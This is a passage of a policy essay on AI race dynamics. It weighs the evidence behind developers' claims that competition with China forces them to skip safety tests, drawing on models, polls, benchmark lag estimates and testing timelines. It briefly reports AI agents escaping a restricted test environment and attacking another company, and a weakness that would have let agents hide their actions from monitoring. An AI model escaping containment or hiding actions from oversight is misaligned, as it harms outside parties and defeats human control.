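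Reputation can also make safety worth its cost. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but a developer that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. In an invented example, the market is worth 100, precautions cost 5, and an unsafe developer works one and a half times as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns half the market minus the cost of precautions, which is 45. An unsafe developer earns 60 if nobody finds out, so ignoring safety is no longer more profitable once the chance of discovery reaches 25%. This calculation leaves out any prize for finishing first and any risk of disaster. By making discovery more likely, outside testing can change a developer's incentives even if the tester has no power to stop a release.

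*To regulate or not* (2019) uses a related model in which a developer that skips precautions risks a setback itself. This gives the developer a reason for caution that it would not have if most of the harm fell on the public.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety:

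- **High trust:** each developer expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** they all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- **Shared downside:** they all lose a lot if nobody is.
- **Low exposure:** a careful developer loses little if another cheats.
- **Low advantage:** a cheat gains little over the others.

They also want people to correct the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. Race framing can encourage that belief by drawing attention to who is ahead and away from what everyone could gain or lose together.

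Even in the race model, every team stands to gain a lot from greater safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the average payoff of a team that doesn't yet know whether it will lead. For two teams with e = 0.5, this is three-quarters of the winner's expected safety, so raising that safety from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise each team's average payoff from 0.15 to 0.6. A team can't get this gain by being careful alone, but all teams would benefit from a rule that bound everyone.

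When a chief executive says her company can't run a safety test because its rivals don't, an outsider can ask whether she would support a law requiring all of them to run it. If competition is the real obstacle, she should welcome that law. She might still object that it wouldn't reach foreign rivals or that the test is useless, but those are separate arguments that need their own evidence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models whether the fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to slow companies down. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The firm with the more capable AI system earns more at the other's expense, but the danger to both grows as the best system moves further beyond what safety research can handle. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour a slower pace. When the danger is moderate,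 racing and holding back are both stable, and each firm does whichever it expects the other to do. Firms can still end up racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

In that middle range, what the firms believe about each other decides what happens, so companies, like governments, can talk themselves into a race.

Some supporters of racing think shared risk changes little. They see the choice between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing also endangers the racer and may bring smaller benefits than supporters expect. The models can't settle the dispute because it depends on how large the shared danger is.

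### What people do in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as such models predict. Participants raced against each other in pairs, each choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

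Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, but the results didn't support them. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as players facing a maximum of 60%. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The most reliable was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker. In the most detailed analyses, the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers accounted for each player's first choice. Because the researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, another experiment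 would need to confirm them. If they hold up, telling engineers that a rival has dropped its precautions could make them drop their own, even if the claim is false.

In longer games, players can lie and make treaties. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as AI companies and as governments, such as those of the United States and China, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An expert in structured interviewing questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

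The facilitators reported that a race usually developed between the companies. Players running companies often engaged in safety-washing, stressing safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. In many games the players split into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. Players found it hard to cooperate unless a government stepped in, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

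The games are better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is. The rules put players in conditions resembling a race, so the frequency of races in the games is weak evidence of how common they would be in the real world. One of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and the findings come from the memories of the people who ran it. Players also risk nothing by starting a war in a game. The finding about companies' internal priorities is harder to dismiss, since the players could have acted in line with what they told governments.

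After four years, the facilitators were more worried about a race leading to war. They were also more willing to accept that China might "win", especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states. In the race model's terms, such an agreement lowers enmity because each side has less to fear from the other's success.

### Why listeners believe the claims

A claim of urgency is usually cheap talk, meaning a statement that does its speaker no more harm if it is false than if it is true. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is close, and that developers would say "the rival is close" 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the claim should then raise her estimate only to 53%. If a false claim did developers so much harm that they made it only 10% of the time, hearing it should raise her estimate to 90%.

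A developer can make its claim more believable with a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. For example, it could show its evidence to independent experts under a contract that fines it heavily for exaggerating. Cheap talk can be sincere, but the legislator would still learn little from a chief executive who believes every word, because one who was wrong would say the same thing. The claim deserves even less weight if the speaker would profit from being believed.

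The evidence for a claim of urgency is often secret, which makes the claim harder to challenge. A company may be relying on its unreleased models, and a government on its spies, and either may have a good reason not to publish. The Intelligence Rising facilitators warn that people who have only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed picture, so an outsider shouldn't assume that a claim is false because its evidence is secret, or treat the secrecy as evidence that it is true. An independent reviewer who has permission to see the material can report whether it supports the claim.

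Fear of blame can also push officials towards speed. If a minister delays a model and a foreign company takes the lead, her opponents can blame the delay. If she lets the developer skip a test, probably nothing will go wrong, and nobody will know whether the decision was reckless. Even after an accident, the developer, the user and the regulator can each blame somebody else. A cautious minister therefore risks more criticism than a careless one, unless carelessness leads to an accident that is obvious and easy to trace.

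Political pressure can also favor caution. Drug agencies are often too cautious, because the public can see the victims of a dangerous medicine that regulators approved but can't easily identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Officials in charge of AI might also become more cautious after a serious accident that investigators could trace to one decision.

People may also have a general tendency to believe the worst of rivals. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that the best-known biases in human judgement mostly favour hawks, the advisers who recommend toughness or force. People tend to attribute a rival's threatening behaviour to the rival's character and their own to their circumstances. They also distrust an offer because the other side made it. In an experiment Kahneman and Renshon described, Israeli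 Jews thought less of their own government's peace plan when told that Palestinians had written it.

In AI, this suggests that Americans may see a new Chinese data centre as preparation for dominance and an American one as a sensible response. For the same reason, they might see a Chinese offer to slow down as a trick. However, Kahneman and Renshon were writing about war, and one of the biases they describe doesn't fit claims of urgency well. They thought leaders were too optimistic about their own side's strength, which should make a developer overestimate its lead. They also accepted that hawks can be right. These biases are a reason to give less weight to how persuasive an adviser is, but they aren't evidence of what the rival is doing.

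Americans seem ready to believe that China is strong in AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey in which researchers asked 2,000 people to rate either American or Chinese AI research. Among those asked about American research, 46% called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% among those asked about Chinese research. The difference was much larger by June 2026, when respondents to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) were three times as likely to name China as the more advanced country as to name the United States, although many weren't sure. People who already believe China is strong in AI will not need much evidence to accept that a rival is close.

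### Whether mentioning China changes support for AI rules

A poll from May 2024 appears to show that warnings about China change voters' views on limiting AI development. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development. It then told them that slowing down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk. Next it asked whether the party would keep to an international agreement, and then it repeated the original question.

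| Preferred policy | Before the China questions | After |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

Support for limits fell by 16 percentage points but remained well ahead of support for speed. The poll had no control group, so some people may have changed their answer because the pollsters asked the same thing twice and seemed to expect a change. The questions also presented only one side, without mentioning what a safety measure might prevent. The sponsor, America's New Majority Project, had a use for the result and advised readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions".

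The GovAI survey included an experiment in which researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read an article that urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Two groups read articles warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on the common good of humanity. The control group read no article. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

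The article about staying ahead changed little. The only clear effect came from the article quoting Musk, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. But all four groups, including the control group, had already read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different messages about a race and couldn't measure the effect of mentioning one. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation rather than safety rules for companies.

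In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), Swartz reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. An earlier poll by the same firm found majority support both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead. Many people evidently want both but choose safety when they have to pick one. Every voter in the later poll saw the comparison with China, so the results can't show how many more would have supported the rules without it.

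People can also find an argument convincing and still reject its conclusion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that gave 1,202 adults the best arguments on both sides. For AI that makes important decisions, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, yet 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use. Respondents also considered a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that limits on America could give its enemies an advantage, but 74% supported the treaty.

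These results come from people who heard both sides, while the public often hears only the claim of urgency. They suggest that the claim is much less persuasive once someone explains what the safety measure is for. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a survey would need to ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about a specific safety rule, with a sentence about China for only one of them. None of these surveys did that, so the 16-point fall in the 2024 poll is stronger evidence that opinion can change than of how much mentioning China changes it.

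Focus groups suggest that some people who worry about China object to AI rules that bind only the United States. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 that tested messages in favour of AI safeguards. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

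The sessions also showed that a concrete event can make warnings easier to believe. Warnings about catastrophe from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei did little to persuade conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced these with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a restricted test environment and attacked another company. Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like science fiction now seemed plausible to them. A frightening story about an AI system can persuade people as easily as one about a rival, so listeners have to ask how relevant either story is to the safety measure in dispute.

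## How to check whether a rival is as close as claimed

There is more public evidence about how close a rival is than about most other parts of a claim of urgency. To use that evidence, an observer needs to know who the rival is, what it is nearly as good at, how many months behind it is and whether the gap is shrinking. A claim such as "China is right behind us" leaves out nearly all of this.

### Close at what?

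In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". Much of the evidence came from Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

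Six days later, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model well below the American frontier. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none of them. The testers called the results preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

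These findings are compatible, because people can like a model's answers even if it is mediocre at hacking. A chief executive who fears losing customers can reasonably cite the Arena ranking and Kimi K3's price, which was 40% lower than Opus 4.8's. A senator who fears foreign cyberattacks should look at the hacking test. A model that is far behind on that test can still be dangerous, since Kimi K3 was far behind and still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

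### Turning scores into months

A lead measured in months can be compared with the length of a delay, but news reports often give the lead as a percentage. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. His figure came from the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Stanford University's figure of a 2.7% performance gap is also a difference in scores. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, a gap of 28%. This gap is about nine times the one in October because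 the two reports compared different models on different tests.

The same difference in capability can produce a large or a tiny difference in scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing which assumes that the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. By this method, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on any task are about 14 times higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows the resulting scores.

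| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 5% | 43% | 38 points |

A small gap between two models' scores may mean that the rival is close, or just that the test is too easy to show the difference. In CAISI's results, two models scored 97% and 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 44% and 78% on an unpublished programming test.

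A large gap in scores can also reflect a lag of only a few months. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 21% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Yet GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The gap in scores was large because American models had improved quickly in those months.

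### Why the estimates in months disagree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months since January. For this estimate, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data and used a generous rule that counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would make the lag six months. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so someone could honestly describe the same gap as four months, six months or more than eight.

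CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used unpublished tasks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, although Z.ai placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch thinks this may be because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests.

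Private tests can instead make a rival look weaker than it is. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores lower than it should. CAISI avoided this by running the models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

CAISI has an interest in the answer, since it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That interest could bias its numbers in either direction, because a wide lead would flatter the government and a narrow one would support requests for money. The British institute, AISI, provides only a partial check, because the two institutes sometimes work together. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short hacking tasks, as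 CAISI also found. On long simulated attacks it was nearly seven months behind, although AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the choice of comparison made little difference for the top models, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. But the categories don't match exactly, since Alibaba also sells closed models, and OpenAI and Google have published open-weight ones.

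### Whether the lead is shrinking

Only estimates made by the same method can show a trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, judging by release dates. But Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

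Later figures suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, up from an estimate of three to six months in September. It attributed the change to tighter American rules on renting out chips and better defences against copying, but didn't explain where the nine-month figure came from. It also described Epoch's finding about hacking as a gap "in intelligence", which is a much broader claim.

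| Date | Source | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | General | Up to 9 months (forecast) |

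These figures show no clear trend. But every lag in the table is longer than ten weeks, so it is hard to argue that a Chinese company would take the lead during a single ten-week test.

### How fast the rival can move

A rival's lag is how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. The lead is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model just 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis index, but it was still 9 points below the best closed model.

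Epoch's data allow a rough estimate of how long a rival would take to close the gap. Moonshot gained 3.4 points in about twelve weeks, between Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 in April. At that pace, closing an 8-point gap would take around six and a half months. The uncertainty in each score is larger than 3.4 points, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a lab described as four months behind may need more than four months to catch up.

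A rival's future pace depends on its resources. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that most of the advantages Americans often attribute to China matter much at the frontier. Some well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so companies in both countries train largely on the same material. Qian concludes that the real constraint is the supply of advanced chips and memory, where China is far behind.

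According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running models. China could partly make up for this by building more chips, and DeepSeek is already moving its software onto Huawei's chips. Chip supply is therefore probably a better early sign than benchmark scores that a rival is catching up.

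Benchmarks also miss models that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch notes that leading closed developers don't always release their best models, which would make the true gap larger than its figure. Chinese companies could be holding models back too. But a chief executive knows what her own company hasn't released, so if she quotes the public figure for her lead, she may know it is too small.

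### When rivals catch up by copying

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit it for much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese companies deny this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a rival can't copy answers that a model refuses to give.

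If rivals catch up mainly by copying, going faster may not widen the lead. Suppose a Chinese company needs five months to copy each new American model. If an American developer skips a ten-week test, its model comes out ten weeks earlier, but so does the copy, and the lead is still five months. Running the test might not shorten the lead either, provided that the developer keeps the model private until release, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. The developer would still lose ten weeks of sales.

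Pure copying is an extreme case. The Bloomberg analyst credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic chips. A company that makes its own discoveries will keep improving while an American model is being tested. But the more a speaker blames distillation for China's progress, the more their argument supports better defences rather than skipping a test before release. If the nine-month forecast is right, stricter chip rules and protection against distillation would add three to six months to the lead, more than a ten-week test could take away.

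### If a short lead could decide the outcome

Defenders of racing argue that, even if all these figures are right, six months might be decisive once AI systems do most AI research. Some object that a shortage of computing power would slow this research down. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, defenders of racing answer that AI could also speed up chip design and production.

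If research ran four times as fast as it does now, a rival six months behind would be missing two years of progress at the present pace. Each month of delay would also mean four times as much lost progress, so this reply does give developers more reason to avoid delay. But that reason applies only to delays in research, and a developer can keep using a model in its own laboratory while outsiders test whether it is safe to sell. The reply has more force against a test that must come before internal use, which is also where a system that escapes control would first do damage.

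Claims that a rival is close also raise the question of how large a lead would be enough. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Without a number, a speaker can use any estimate to argue against slowing down, by calling a two-month lead too small and a nine-month lead too valuable to give up. An observer should ask the speaker for that number before discussing estimates.

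### Whether China is running the same race

A rival can be close behind in AI and still have different goals. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes Chinese officials who prioritize secure supply chains and getting AI into use across the economy. Chinese companies have limited computing power and believe that rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off, and officials seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give forbidden answers about Tiananmen Square, and technology that could stir up unrest.

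But Chan also reports that Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself and trying to move faster to narrow the gap. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models among the most advanced in China. This evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies want the best models, but not that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence.

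Senior Chinese advisers have also rejected a slowdown. On 30 November 2026, Amodei and Altman published essays warning about the pace of AI development. Two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong on the question, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relaying reporting by the South China Morning Post). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. China's Foreign Ministry had already dismissed similar proposals in September as an attempt to preserve American supremacy.

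These statements are good evidence that China would not automatically join an American pause, but much weaker evidence that it would reject safety tests. Gong wanted AI companies to face strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which are among those that most worry American critics. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set. According to Chan, China's existing tests before release are aimed mainly at political and social risks, but an American executive still can't cite the Hong Kong discussion as evidence that China has refused to test its models.

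Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears slowing down would leave China further behind. If so, Chinese companies are trying to catch up partly because of the American lead, and would probably keep trying whether or not an American company ran another safety test.

### When the nearest rival is American

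For most of the leading American developers, the closest competitor is another American company. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's best model 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the American companies could easily be different. In November, Tom's Hardware found OpenAI, Google and Meta all between Anthropic's leading model and the best Chinese one.

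A chief executive may be right that a ten-week test would lose her company the lead, because a competitor in the same city could overtake it in three weeks. But she is wrong if she adds that China would take the lead.

Congress could solve her problem by requiring every American developer to run the tests, though that would shorten the national lead. If China is six months behind and the tests stop all American progress for ten weeks, the lead falls to a little under four months. If research continues during the tests, the lead shrinks by less. That loss matters, and a legislator can weigh it, but it is much less alarming than the prospect of China winning.

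Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a leading developer can slow down for a while. In the November essays, as Faisal describes them, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, largely to improve security, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks is less than half the shortest lag in the table, so the two companies probably risked losing ground mainly to each other or to Google.

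An observer can ask any developer that cites competition with China how much time it leads the nearest Chinese company by, and how much it leads the nearest American one by. If a safety measure would take longer than the lead over the American company but less time than the lead over the Chinese one, the developer could take the measure and still be ahead of the Chinese company, so competition with China is a poor argument for skipping it. The developer would, however, have a good argument for making its American competitors take the same measure.

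## How to check how much time a safety measure costs

An outside test can take ten weeks but delay a launch by only one, because the developer may need the other nine anyway to fix bugs, write instructions and prepare its servers for customers. A chief executive who objects that such a test takes ten weeks is giving its length, but her claim of urgency depends on the delay, which is how much later the model comes out than it would have without the test. A safety measure delays a launch only if it lengthens what project managers call the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must wait for one another.

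| Measure | What has to wait | Claim of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report on finished tests | Almost nothing | Weakest |
| Testing during development | Little, unless the tests start late or find a defect | Weak |
| Holding back a finished model | Sales, but not research | Stronger |
| Pausing training | The next model, and later models that build on it | Strongest |

The order is only a rough guide. A test that finds a serious defect can lead to a hold, and a report will be late if the tests it relies on are late.

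Some measures use computing power, and a developer can work out how much delay that would cause. When OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training, it estimated that the monitoring needed roughly 20% of the computing power that the models themselves used while running, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). With a fixed number of chips, ten weeks of running the models would then take twelve. Training as a whole would probably slow down by less than that, because running the model is only one part of it. OpenAI could also avoid the delay by paying to rent 20% more chips.

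### How testing periods got shorter

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to the Financial Times. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

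Later that year OpenAI gave outside testers more time. According to the o1 system card, red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, worked on early versions of o1 from the beginning of August to the middle of September 2024, and on the full model from October to early December. OpenAI released the preview on 12 September and the full model on 5 December, so testing overlapped with development. Six weeks or more of testing may therefore have added very little delay.

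In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's next major model, o3, had less than a week to test it. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

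Both sides could be right. Automation can shorten an existing test, such as a fixed set of questions about viruses. It helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of, which may take a tester weeks of trying things. If OpenAI wants credit for saving time through automation, it can say which tests it automated and how long the rest took.

The contrast between six months and a few days also exaggerates the change somewhat. GPT-4's capabilities were harder to anticipate than those of o3, which built on a model that outsiders had tested a few months earlier. The figure for o3 applied only to some testers, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The most important number for judging a claim of urgency is how much later o3 would have come out if every tester had had, say, six weeks, and none of the reports gives it.

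A drawback of testing during development is that the testers work on unfinished versions. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI said the versions it tested were "basically identical" to the ones it released. A developer can reduce this problem by running the long tests early and repeating the most important ones on the final version, which might take days.

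Since then, some outside evaluators have begun working inside the companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started using embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Embedded evaluators can start before a model is finished, so a developer that uses them has less reason to say that outside testing would delay its launch.

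The incidents of 2026 also changed what the tests need to cover. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an evaluation inside the company, so a test just before release would have come too late. Checks on internal work can interrupt training, so they take more time than the tests disputed in 2024 and 2025.

### Reports that came late or not at all

Three developers released models in 2025 without a system card:

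| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Never published |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

Google told TechCrunch that it considered the March release experimental, that it had already done safety tests, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model. Grok 4 had no card either. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results.

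None of these replies is about time, which is unsurprising because publishing a report takes very little time once the tests are finished. A few employees can write it while engineers prepare the launch, and the developer can keep training its next model. If a company blames competition for a missing report, an observer should look for another explanation. The tests may be unfinished, the results may be embarrassing, or nobody senior may have thought the report was worth the trouble.

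OpenAI's reason is better than Google's. If GPT-4.1 was less capable than models with published cards, a new card would probably have told the public little about catastrophic risk. Even so, a two-page note with test results could have supported the claim that it was less capable. Calling a model experimental, as Google did, doesn't reduce what its users can do with it.

When a developer launches without a test report, the most useful question is whether it had finished its tests by then. If it had, it could have published the results within days. If it hadn't, the unfinished tests are a much bigger problem than the missing report, and the question becomes how long those tests would have taken.

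### Holding back a finished model

Delaying a model's release postpones revenue and gives rivals a chance to win customers. It has much less effect on research, because the developer can keep using the model internally. A delay can therefore reduce a company's commercial lead more than its lead in capability.

OpenAI accepted such a delay for an open-weight model in July 2025. It had already postponed the release by a month, and a week before the new date Sam Altman postponed it again, this time indefinitely, for more safety tests. He explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. That same day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to *Techcrunch*, the Greek site Liberal.gr's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI released its own model on 5 August, about three weeks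 late. A rival's launch evidently doesn't force a developer to skip its tests, although OpenAI had less to lose here than with its main paid products.

Anthropic provides better evidence that holding back a model can set a company back significantly. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic. Four months is long enough for that to be plausible. But Amodei is a chief executive defending his record, and a company that wants credit for its caution has a reason to say that the caution set it back. In late November Anthropic still had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index, so the hold didn't permanently end its lead.

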